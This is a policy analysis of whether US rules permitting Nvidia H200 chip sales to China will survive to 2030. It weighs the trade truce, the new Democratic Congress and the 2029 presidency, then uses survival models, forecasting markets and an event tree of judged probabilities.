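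That rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's official summary mentioned chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The leaders may still have discussed them. China's summary also left out the truce and rare earths, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), and International Business Times quotes Bessent describing a "robust discussion" of trade and AI.

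Trump told Fox News that week that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. If he means it, future talks could cover raising the export ceiling above the H200 as well as keeping it there.

### Beijing's threat and its restraint

China's Commerce Ministry said on 17 November that the remote-access rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures if the US side insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

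Chinese officials could have carried out the threat simply by letting their suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expire on 27 November. Three days before that deadline, they extended the suspension to 27 January. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

By 4 December China had not announced any countermeasure that it tied to the remote-access rule. On 30 November it introduced export licences for certain advanced robots, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes these as a response to US robot restrictions from July. The next day the Commerce Ministry criticised the remote-access rule again, in a long list of complaints reported in The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

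Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg that China was being patient because different US agencies had "different practices". That explanation lets Chinese officials blame the rule on parts of the administration while staying on good terms with Trump. Xi also has a domestic reason to avoid a crisis, because he is expected to seek a fourth term at a Communist Party congress in 2027. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics points out that US officials presented the rule as closing a loophole, so China could choose not to treat it as a new restriction.

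These explanations suggest that China has postponed retaliation and might still carry it out. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next US chip measure goes further. China may instead have been bluffing, and two and a half weeks of restraint cannot rule that out. In August and with the robot licences, China mostly answered US restrictions with measures of a similar kind and size. It would make sense to save rare earths for a bigger dispute.

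### What comes due by the end of January

Xi is expected at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The truce ends less than four weeks later.

| Date | Event | Without a new decision |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | The truce stays in place until January |
| 29 December 2026 | China's robot export controls begin | Exporters need licences |
| 10 January 2027 | Trade truce ends | The affiliates rule and China's October 2025 rare-earth controls return, and tariff relief ends |
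| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its minerals ban ends | China again bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |

The H200 rule has no expiry date and neither government has announced that it depends on the truce, so legal access would continue if the truce lapsed. The New York Times found ties between approved companies and blacklisted firms, so a revived affiliates rule could still exclude some buyers.

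Another short extension looks more likely than a lapse. Bessent said in September that he was open to simply continuing the arrangement, and China extended its minerals suspension even after the remote-access rule. The main dispute in early December was over tariffs. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess factory capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). That rate was in line with what the two governments had already agreed, though US officials warned that they could double it if talks collapsed.

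The defence bill could cause a bigger dispute, because it might reach Trump between the Miami meeting and the end of the truce. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects China to retaliate strongly against all three chip-control bills, particularly the MATCH Act. China could therefore cut off mineral exports over controls on chipmaking machines, even while the H200 remained legal to sell. The administration would then have to decide whether to stop H200 sales in response.

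### The case that bargaining protects the sales

If the administration ended H200 sales, China could restrict mineral exports, and US factories would feel the effects quickly. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council says export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. Officials who want the truce to last therefore have a reason to leave the rule unchanged. The administration also couldn't claim that it was closing a loophole, since Trump announced the sales himself.

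The record of such retaliation is mixed. In December 2024, China banned gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States in response to new chip controls, but the Biden administration issued the even broader AI Diffusion Rule the following month. China's response to the affiliates rule succeeded within weeks, probably because it involved rare earths, which far more American manufacturers need and cannot easily replace. After the remote-access rule, China threatened countermeasures but kept exporting the minerals.

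It is also unclear how strongly China would respond to losing the H200. Zhou says the response to US restrictions will depend on how much they hurt Chinese interests, especially companies. Beijing is limiting H200 imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping, so a ban would do little immediate damage. Before the remote-access rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If losing much of that did not provoke a minerals ban, losing chips that Beijing mostly keeps out probably wouldn't either. China might still retaliate over the accumulated US restrictions, even if the H200 ban itself did little harm.

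China's leverage should also weaken over time. The US government is paying for new mines and refineries, and in November Trump promoted mineral deals with India, Australia and Japan. New supplies take years to develop, so they will matter more in 2029 than in 2027.

### What is traded can be taken back

The opposite argument is that using chips in trade talks makes access less secure. A president who allows sales as part of a deal can stop them if China breaks it, without any new evidence that the chips are dangerous. US officials already accuse China of falling short on farm purchases and rare earths.

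Export controls have also become a more convenient penalty since the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs on 20 February 2026. The administration turned to section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair trade practices but requires an investigation first. It opened an investigation in March and did not announce the planned tariffs until late November, whereas BIS could stop H200 sales within days.

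The administration has complained about China's magnet shipments and threatened tariffs, but it has not withdrawn H200 licences as a punishment. The US government also collects 25 per cent of the chips' value, and Trump has personally backed Jensen Huang, so he has reasons to keep the sales going. In October 2025 both countries threatened to escalate, and the dispute ended when both suspended controls.

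On this evidence, bargaining has helped keep the H200 rule in place more than it has threatened it. But much of that protection depends on Trump and Xi both wanting a truce. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would be no trouble between their countries while the two of them were in charge, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Trump leaves office in January 2029. If the truce breaks down before then, the protection could end abruptly, because officials who had delayed restrictions to preserve the truce would no longer have that reason to wait.

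### If Beijing does not want the chips enough to pay for them

Both arguments assume that China values the H200. If it doesn't, offering more H200s won't get the United States more magnets. Chinese negotiators would ask for something else, such as Blackwell chips, an end to the affiliates rule or looser limits on remote access. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls", which is a different aim from buying more of an old chip.

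A threat to stop the sales would also have little effect, so US officials would have less reason to use the H200 as a penalty. But they would have less to fear from banning its export for domestic reasons, perhaps after another scandal. The rule could then last for years because neither government cared enough to bargain over it, or a president could repeal it to look tough with little risk.

China's demand for the H200 could change, though. Chinese companies already pay several times the earlier price for the servers, and the government lets in small batches for training. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggling would provide another 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Smuggling and computing capacity rented abroad would together supply almost two fifths of the forecast total, and US officials are now trying to cut off both. If they succeed, Beijing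 will probably have to let in more licensed chips or accept slower progress in AI.

That would make the H200 more useful to both sides in bargaining. China would have more to lose from a ban, so a ban would be a more effective US penalty and China would have more reason to threaten retaliation. The effect would probably be greatest in 2027 and 2028. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says the Chinese government's priority is to end dependence on the United States within two to three years, and even partial success would make the H200 less valuable to China by 2030. An early sign of higher demand would be larger import approvals after mid-February 2027, when foreign data centres already serving Chinese companies reach the deadline for US licences.

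## What the new Congress and the president elected in 2028 could change

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, but Trump can veto any tighter chip controls Congress passes while he is in office. His successor takes office on 20 January 2029, roughly halfway between December 2026 and the end of 2030, and could end the H200 policy within days, without asking Congress, if he or she dislikes it.

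### The midterm results

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three seats were still undecided. In Minnesota a Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount, and two Louisiana districts hold runoffs on 12 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats rose from 47 seats to 56. About 56 per cent of voters chose Democrats for the House and 42 per cent chose Republicans, the widest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026).

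From January, Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote and which investigations begin. Passing laws will be harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over at least four Republican senators. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators. Before the election, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, though he later suggested he might cooperate on healthcare.

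The election result is only a weak mandate for export controls. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues, but those voters may have been thinking of anything from electricity bills to jobs. Democrats plan to spend their first 100 days mainly on living costs and health insurance, which will leave less time for chip bills.

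### What the incoming leaders have said

House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11. He told reporters he "strongly" supports the chip provisions in the Senate's defence bill, The Korea Times reported. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, also wants tougher restrictions. He has promised to investigate the administration and Nvidia's executives, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (The Korea Times, 2026).

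Elizabeth Warren matters most for export policy because she will probably chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees it. UA.News' *Elizabeth Warren to chair US Senate Banking Committee in January* reports that an aide listed tighter controls on AI chips among her priorities, alongside credit card rates and prediction markets. In a November statement quoted in WFTV's *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*, Warren and the Republican Jim Banks said that members of Congress had urged the Commerce Department earlier in 2026 to "suspend or reconsider" Nvidia's licences for China.

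Eastland reports that before Jensen Huang appeared at the 3 December hearing, Warren summed up one of the three chip bills as "Don't send chips to China". But the AI OVERWATCH Act, which she sponsors with Banks, would let BIS keep licensing the H200. A bill she wrote as chair might be stricter, although she would need Republican votes to pass it.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would normally become its chairman. He wants to know why the administration did not "carefully vet and reject" H200 applications (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks Issues Statement on Transcribed Interview with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). He and two colleagues also told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that national security must come before sales targets (Hindustan Times, *Democrats demand answers on Trump’s AI policy*).

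These statements do not promise a complete ban on H200 sales. The Republicans whose votes Democrats would need have been even less specific. According to WFTV, the three Republican committee chairmen investigating Nvidia spoke of smuggling and military use after the company reinstated Jensen Huang. Smuggling is already illegal, so a lawmaker can condemn it without opposing sales that Trump has approved.

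### Investigations

Taking control will give Democrats less new access to licensing records than might be expected, because ECRA already entitles the senior member of each party on the relevant committees to request BIS's information. Warren used that right in July, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). But the law leaves publication to the full committee, which the majority controls. The records Brian Mast released stop on 11 May 2026. A Democratic committee could publish later records and keep releasing new ones, which would show whether BIS became stricter after the November scandal.

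Committee chairs can also issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents, which work well on companies. On 12 November, three Republican chairmen gave Jensen Huang until 8 p.m. the next day to agree to an interview or receive a subpoena, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). Huang agreed to the interview. *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (Curi, 2026) points out that Warren could extend such demands to Nvidia's board.

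Subpoenas to the administration are weaker because the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, decides whether to prosecute officials who defy them. Congress can sue instead, but a case could easily outlast the two-year term of the House that brought it. The White House has claimed that some of the planned investigations may amount to "blatant criminality".

The early testimony suggests what Democrats will pursue. According to Meeks, Jensen Huang said that the administration had asked Nvidia to donate to Trump's White House ballroom, and that the company did so shortly before Trump allowed H200 sales. Meeks says testimony the next day from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, showed that Trump had initiated the plan to collect a share of Nvidia's H200 profits and had at first demanded half. Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on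 GPU export fees* notes that Meeks offered no evidence that the donation was a condition of the licences. Both interviews took place behind closed doors, and Meeks opposes the administration, so the full transcripts may look less damaging than his account.

Congressional investigations can discourage companies from using export licences, even though they can't revoke them. Nvidia stopped shipping to China while Republicans were still running the inquiries, and two years of Democratic inquiries would give it more reason not to resume. BIS officials may also approve fewer doubtful buyers if they expect a hostile committee to review their decisions. In the longer term, investigations could have a greater effect if they found that money had influenced the H200 decision. Trump's successor could then repeal the rule as a response to corruption, without having to win the argument over selling chips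 to China.

### New laws, spending conditions and vetoes

If the chip provisions in the pending defence bill become law, the new Congress will mostly supervise how BIS carries them out. If they fail, Democrats can bring them back. Trump would lose little by vetoing a separate chip bill, so Democrats would do better to attach the provisions to a bill he needs. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution makes this point about the current bill in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*. He says Trump wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign almost anything that comes with them.

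The same would be true of the next two annual defence bills, which Congress normally finishes in December. Republican leaders dropped the GAIN AI Act in 2025 when negotiators merged the House and Senate versions of that year's bill. Democrats will lead both chambers when the next two bills reach that stage. But each bill will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Democrats may prefer to use Trump's need for it to win concessions on the war or military spending rather than on chip exports.

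Congress could also add one sentence to the law that funds the Commerce Department, barring BIS from using its budget to approve H200 sales to China. Export rules would still allow the licences, but officials could not lawfully work on them, which would in effect reverse the policy. In a close precedent, the same annual spending bill has since 2011 barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate with the Chinese government unless it meets strict conditions. Congress has renewed this restriction under Obama, Trump and Biden.

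Trump could stop such a condition only by vetoing the department's whole budget and risking a partial government shutdown. The condition would usually expire with the budget after a year, so Congress would have to renew it each time. This would be the Democrats' quickest way to stop new licences without a permanent law, but none of the incoming leaders mentions it in the statements described above.

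Trump keeps considerable freedom in the meantime, because BIS can raise the performance ceiling, approve more buyers or process applications faster unless a law forbids it. The Senate can slow his appointments, including any replacement for Jeffrey Kessler at BIS, but acting officials can do much of the work. The most likely outcome for 2027 and 2028 is therefore more disclosure and slower licensing, with H200 sales still legal. A full ban would probably happen only if Trump accepted it in exchange for something he wanted more.

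### The president who takes office in 2029

Several possible Republican candidates for 2028 have some record on chips or Nvidia. Vice President JD Vance joined Trump in pressing the company's board to take Jensen Huang back, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly warned of the counterintelligence risks. Neither action shows where they stand on H200 sales. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri took a clearer position in January 2025, when he introduced a bill to prohibit exports of AI technology to China.

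A Democratic president's position is easier to predict than a Republican's, even before the nominee is known. Democratic leaders in both chambers want tighter controls, and a Democratic administration wrote the 2022 and 2023 chip rules. A Democrat who kept the H200 policy would also be defending a decision that the party had spent two years investigating. A Republican would be freer to either keep Trump's policy or side with the party's China hawks.

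Even a president who opposes the H200 policy might not act at once. Biden took office in January 2021 and issued his first major chip controls in October 2022, more than 20 months later. At that pace, a new president's restrictions would arrive in late 2030, just before the forecast period ends. But repealing the H200 policy would be much simpler than designing those controls, since BIS would only have to restore its old review policy. Repeal within a few months seems more realistic if the president considers it a priority.

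### The case that sales keep China dependent

David Sacks and Jensen Huang argue that American chips in Chinese data centres benefit the United States. If Chinese developers can buy from Nvidia, they will write their software for its chips, and Huawei will have less revenue to develop better chips. Chinese AI will then depend on a supplier whose sales Washington can block.

Huawei's growth is probably the best evidence that restrictions help Chinese chipmakers. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion article by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He argues that customers who have invested in a competing system are hard to win back, which is plausible because developers have to adapt their software to each maker's chips.

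But Huawei's growth is weak evidence about what H200 sales would do. Although US rules allowed the sales in that half-year, none of the chips had reached China by May, mainly because Beijing was discouraging purchases. Permission alone did not hold Huawei back, but Sacks and Huang could fairly reply that their policy was never properly tested, since it can work only if Chinese companies receive the chips.

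Beijing's behaviour raises a deeper problem for them, because the power to cut China off, which would make its dependence useful to the United States, also gives China a good reason to avoid becoming dependent. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that the purpose of imports was "to catch up better", as quoted by Khawam. Beijing has reportedly required companies to buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. If it allows H200 imports mainly for training and reserves other work for Huawei, Chinese developers get help where they need it most while Huawei keeps its customers.

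### The case that chips are China's main constraint

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls the shortage of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. On this view, every H200 sale helps China catch up by easing the one shortage it cannot quickly fix itself.

Pottinger relies partly on what Chinese scientists say. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, citing the lack of computing power as the main reason. Another scientist thought the gap might be widening. Scientists at companies that want more chips have a reason to emphasise the shortage, but the high prices Chinese buyers pay for H200 servers support the claim.

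The potential sales are also large compared with Chinese production. By Khawam's estimate, the nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents allowed under the January rule are about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026, which implies domestic output of about 450,000. Huawei's reported shipments are hard to reconcile with this estimate. If all 572,000 chips were Ascend 910Cs, each about three quarters as powerful as an H200, they would equal roughly 430,000 H200s in six months, nearly as many as the estimate implies for the whole year. Some were probably weaker models, and Huawei may have used parts it had obtained abroad earlier. If these factors don't explain the difference, the shortage was less severe than Khawam's figure suggests.

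Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, argues that no policy can allow the sales, be practical to enforce and protect national security all at once, so the United States should ban exports of all AI chips to China. Two researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, concluded that BIS would struggle to verify what sellers certify about their Chinese customers. The empty offices of two approved buyers support their conclusion.

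Beijing has turned the chips away, which supporters of the sales can cite as evidence that they are not so valuable. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis thinks China wants to build its own industry while getting the best chips it can in the meantime. The government's limits on imports are fairly consistent with Chinese developers' demand for the chips if Beijing accepts slower progress now in order to be independent later.

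The evidence of a shortage is stronger than the evidence that sales create dependence, but a new president could take a position between the two. The AI OVERWATCH Act already does this by allowing older chips and blocking better ones. The H200 will be old by 2029, so the main dispute may well be over whether to allow more powerful chips. A president who accepts Sacks's argument will have to allow sales of something newer to keep Chinese developers interested, while one who accepts McGuire's can go back to blocking sales.

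### Which controls outlasted a president

Several earlier controls on technology for China, or on Chinese companies, have faced a new president or a hostile Congress.

| Measure | Who imposed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Easier licensing of commercial satellites, 1996 | Clinton administration | Congress reversed it by statute in 1998 |
| Commercial satellites treated as weapons for export, 1998 | Congress | Congress relaxed it in January 2013 but kept a ban on exports to China |
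| Huawei added to the Entity List, 2019 | Trump administration | Biden kept and tightened it |
| Forced sale of TikTok, 2024 | Congress | Trump delayed enforcement for about a year |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Biden administration | Trump dropped it within four months |

Huawei stayed on the Entity List under Biden without a statute requiring it. When Biden nominated Gina Raimondo as commerce secretary in 2021, she at first declined to promise that Huawei would remain listed. After Republican senators objected, she wrote that she had no reason to believe that the companies on the list should not be there. Huawei would stay listed unless the administration acted to remove it, and removal would have looked like a concession to China. The administration later approved fewer licences for sales to Huawei and revoked some.

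The AI Diffusion Rule had weaker support. Biden's officials issued it a week before he left office, and most companies did not have to comply until May 2025, so Trump could drop it before anyone had adjusted to it. It also restricted sales to many friendly countries, whose governments disliked it. Warren has complained that dropping the rule disabled another safeguard, which requires contract chipmakers such as TSMC to check who they are making chips for. She says the safeguard depended on the worldwide licence requirement that Trump stopped enforcing.

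Trump kept most of Biden's other chip controls on China but loosened the review policy for the H200, so even a control on China that both parties once supported may not survive. The cases here are too few to calculate a survival rate, but they suggest that a president can more easily keep a predecessor's restriction on China than a predecessor's permission to sell, because somebody has to defend the permission whenever a sale causes trouble.

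The closest precedent for Congress ending such a permission is commercial satellite licensing. Clinton moved it to the Commerce Department in 1996, and Congress moved it back about two years later. One member of Congress who voted for that law has since written in Townhall that it was a mistake, because foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. By 2012 the Obama administration had concluded that most commercial satellites did not need such strict controls, but it could not loosen them until Congress changed the law. The Commerce Department resumed licensing most satellites in November 2014. Even then, each export to China needed a presidential waiver.

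### How a president can ignore a law

The TikTok law shows that a statute can be less binding than the satellite case suggests. In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business by 19 January 2025 or have the app barred from American app stores. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was already well advanced. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

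On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days. He then extended the delay several times, until a deal for TikTok's US business closed in January 2026. Apple and Google returned TikTok to their app stores only in February 2025, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

A president could try the same with a ban on chip sales. BIS could issue a licence that the statute forbade, or the Justice Department could promise not to prosecute unlicensed exports. Courts might do little to stop this, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. But Nvidia would take a serious risk by accepting, because Congress would be scrutinising the company and a later administration could prosecute it for shipments made on a previous president's promise. The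 China trade is too small a part of Nvidia's business to justify that risk.

Presidents will find it easier to evade duties that fall on officials, such as the reports and certifications in the chip bills. Sellers would still have a valid licence, so they would have less reason to fear prosecution.

### What would be hardest to undo

Legal access has little protection against a new president, who could have BIS restore the presumption of denial and revoke licences that had years left to run. Even if Congress wrote the January rule's conditions into law, as Banks's July version seems to do, BIS could still refuse every application. Congress could in theory require approvals, but neither party's leaders have shown any interest in doing so.

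A permanent statutory ban would be much harder to undo, because a president who wanted to resume sales would need both chambers to change the law, which usually takes 60 votes in the Senate. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would expire before the next president took office. A ban that depended on officials' judgement would stop blocking sales before it formally ended.

Chips already running in China are the only form of access that a later president could not take back. If Trump wanted his policy to outlast him, his best option would be to get as many H200s as possible delivered before January 2029. The cap on Chinese sales, Nvidia's remaining stock and Beijing's import limits would all restrict deliveries. But chips delivered in 2028 could still be working at the end of 2030, even if the next president ended legal access in early 2029.

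## Estimating the chance that access lasts to 2030

On 31 December 2030, US rules might permit H200 sales while almost no chips reach China, or BIS might be refusing every application. BIS could reverse its own refusals within days, but undoing a ban passed by Congress would take another law. The table divides the possibilities into five outcomes that do not overlap.

| Outcome | Test on 31 December 2030 |
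|---|---|
| Legal and substantial | BIS may license H200-level chips but nothing above the January 2026 ceiling, and at least 100,000 licensed chips reached the mainland during 2030 |
| Legal, few delivered | The same rules apply, but fewer than 100,000 chips arrived |
| Closed by executive action | BIS refuses licences for H200-level chips but could resume them without a new law |
| Closed by statute | A law stops BIS from issuing the licences |
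| Widened | BIS may license data-centre chips above 21,000 TPP, however many arrive |

In its best quarter so far, Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China. Even if all of that came from the H200, it would amount to slightly fewer than 100,000 chips. Some may have come from other chips, since Nvidia did not give a separate figure for the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The threshold of 100,000 is therefore low for a whole year, but reaching it would still require regular imports.

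If BIS keeps the rule but approves no licences for years, the outcome is "legal, few delivered". The outcome is the same if Nvidia and AMD no longer make any chip that qualifies. A spending bill that bars BIS from working on the licences closes access by statute, and so does a legal freeze that is still in force.

### A constant chance of reversal

The simplest model assumes that a policy still in force is equally likely to end in any short period. If the hazard rate is λ per year, the chance that the policy ends in a short interval Δt is about λΔt. To last t years it must survive every interval in turn, and multiplying those chances together gives

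S(t) = exp(−λt)

where S(t) is the chance that it has not ended by time t. From early December 2026 to the end of 2030, t is 4.07 years.

| Hazard rate λ, per year | Chance of ending within one year | Chance of lasting to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 13% |

The record since April 2025 doesn't show which row is right, because the rate depends on when the count starts. One ban on direct sales in about 20 months gives a rate of 0.6 a year, but starting the count a month later gives zero.

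The January rule has also survived for almost eleven months, which is weak evidence that the hazard rate is low. The rule had a 92 per cent chance of surviving this long if the rate is 0.1 a year, and a 64 per cent chance if it is 0.5. Suppose the three rates in the table seemed equally likely in January 2026. Averaging the last column then gives a 39 per cent chance that the rule lasts from now to the end of 2030. Updating on the eleven months with Bayes' rule raises that only to 42 per cent.

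Averaging the rates before calculating survival gives a rate of 0.28 and a 32 per cent chance that access lasts to 2030. That is too low, because it understates the chance that the policy is one of the durable ones. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes long survival more likely than the average rate suggests.

### Still open, or never closed?

The formula above treats the end of a policy as permanent, but the H20 ban of April 2025 lasted only about three months. A better model lets closed access reopen at a rate μ per year. If access is open today, the chance that it is open at time t is

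P(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × exp(−(λ + μ)t)

The first term is the share of time that access would be open in the long run. The second is the added probability from access being open now, which shrinks over time. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, the first term is 33 per cent and the second falls to about 3 per cent by the end of 2030. At that point, access has a 36 per cent chance of being open, but only a 13 per cent chance of having stayed open throughout.

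The reopening rate is at least as uncertain as the hazard rate. BIS cut off H100-class chips in October 2022 and opened a way for the H200 in January 2026. That gap of more than three years suggests a rate of about 0.3 a year, while the H20 ban suggests a rate of 4. The lower rate is probably the better guide if a president bans the sales because he or she objects to them, and the higher rate if the ban is a bargaining move.

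The two questions are easy to confuse because "Will access last until 2030?" could mean either. News coverage adds to the confusion because it reports a ban as the end of a policy, even if officials drop the ban a few months later. A rate of 0.25 with no reopening also gives 36 per cent, so two forecasters could publish the same figure while one expects a single permanent decision and the other expects repeated changes.

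A prediction market on the H20 shows how much a forecast's wording matters. Manifold's *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* (2025) covered only the legal position on 31 August 2025, and any licence in effect that day would make the answer No. In early August, traders betting play money put the chance of a ban at 20 per cent. BIS began issuing licences that month. Anyone who had predicted in March that H20 sales would be legal at the end of August was therefore right, even though sales did not stay legal throughout that period.

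The total time that access is open also matters, because chips keep working after a ban. A closure in 2030 would reduce the stock of chips in China much less than one in 2027. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, access would be open for an average of 2.2 of the 4.07 years.

### The risk is not spread evenly

Several of the decisions that could end access are due at known times. Trump signed last year's defence bill on 18 December, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), so this year's could well become law within weeks. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and a new president takes office on 20 January 2029. An estimate that assumes a constant rate gives access the same chance of ending in an ordinary week in mid-2028 as in the week of any of these events.

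A model with the wrong timing can still give the right answer for the end of 2030, because the chance of access lasting until then depends only on the total hazard that builds up by that date. At 0.25 a year the total is about 1.02, which gives the 36 per cent in the table. If half of that total fell before the end of January 2027, the chance of lasting to the end of 2030 would be the same, but the chance of lasting through January would be 60 per cent instead of 96. The two models would therefore give very different estimates of how many chips will arrive in 2027.

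The hazard rate also depends on who is president. To end the H200 sales, Trump would have to reverse a decision he announced himself, whereas his successor would not be committed to it.

### What forecasters have predicted

Published forecasts mostly look only a few months ahead, and several ask about something other than legal access.

*Will chips covered by the 2022 US export controls be exported* (Lawrence, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, comes closest to covering the period through 2030. It asked whether such chips would go to China before 2024, 2026 or 2032. The question opened in March 2023 and attracted 15 forecasters, but Metaculus annulled all three parts in March 2025, so there is no scored forecast for any of the dates.

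Kalshi, an exchange where people bet money on events, ran a market that pays out if a listed source confirms that "one or more Nvidia H200 chips" physically reached mainland China before 1 January 2027. Licences, orders and deliveries to Hong Kong do not count. Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026) reports that the price implied a 7 per cent chance until 19 May 2026, when it jumped to 79 per cent in a day, and that no news that day explained the jump. By 3 June the price was down to 65 per cent and traders had spent only about $5,300 in total, according to ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?*, which is little enough for one or two people to move the price.

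Reports in August that ByteDance and Tencent were taking deliveries appear to meet Kalshi's test, so the higher prices were more accurate. But a single chip would have met the test, so those prices are weak evidence of whether China will receive chips in large numbers.

Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024) covered orders of AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. Its 29 forecasters put the chance at 50 per cent, and the answer was Yes. An order is even weaker evidence of delivery than a licence, as the "not shipped" entries in the Commerce Department's records show.

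Two questions concerned chips stronger than the H200. Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed* asked whether exports of such chips to China would be permitted before 14 March 2026, and resolved No. Manifold's *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* asks whether Nvidia will again sell China its best chips, as it did before the 2022 controls, by 1 April 2027. In May 2026 traders put the chance at 24 per cent. This seems far too high, because Trump has repeatedly said China should not get that generation of chips. Some traders may have been thinking of the H200.

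Forecasts about new restrictions have also changed sharply. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded controls on advanced AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. The consensus fell from 55 per cent in May to 10 per cent three weeks before the deadline, partly because less time was left. In May forecasters thought tighter controls more likely than not, but in December Trump announced the H200 sales.

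In 2023, Good Judgment Open asked whether the United States would impose a licence requirement on Nvidia's A800 before 10 November. The crowd put the chance at 10 per cent. BIS published a rule covering the A800 in October, but the answer was still No because the question counted a restriction only from the day it took effect. A badly worded question about 2030 could likewise make a correct forecast misleading if a new president announced a ban that December.

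Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace on 3 December that there was "as much as a 65% chance" that at least a couple of the bills in Congress would pass. He said this before Eastland reported that the last lawmaker had approved all three, which she wrote "greatly increases the odds". John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. None of them gave a probability that H200 sales would end.

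Analysts of the H200 policy have been just as cautious. In a Council on Foreign Relations collection to which McGuire contributed, another analyst wrote after Trump's H200 announcement that the controls could always return if the administration changed its approach to China. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that no law stopped the administration from revising the rule. The lack of a legal barrier makes it easy to reverse the policy or raise the ceiling, but doesn't show which is more likely.

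### An event tree

The published forecasts are too narrow to combine into an estimate for 2030, so the probabilities in this tree are judgements. Each is the probability of an event given that the events before it have happened.

| Period | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Defence bill | H200 licensing stays legal, or becomes legal again after a pause | 95% |
| Rest of Trump's term | Licensing is legal on 20 January 2029, if it survived the bill | 80% |
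| November 2028 | A Democrat wins the presidency | 55% |
| 2029–2030, Democrat | Licensing is legal at the end of 2030, if it was legal at the inauguration | 45% |
| 2029–2030, Republican | The same | 75% |
| 2029–2030, either party | Licensing is legal at the end of 2030, if it was closed at the inauguration | 15% |

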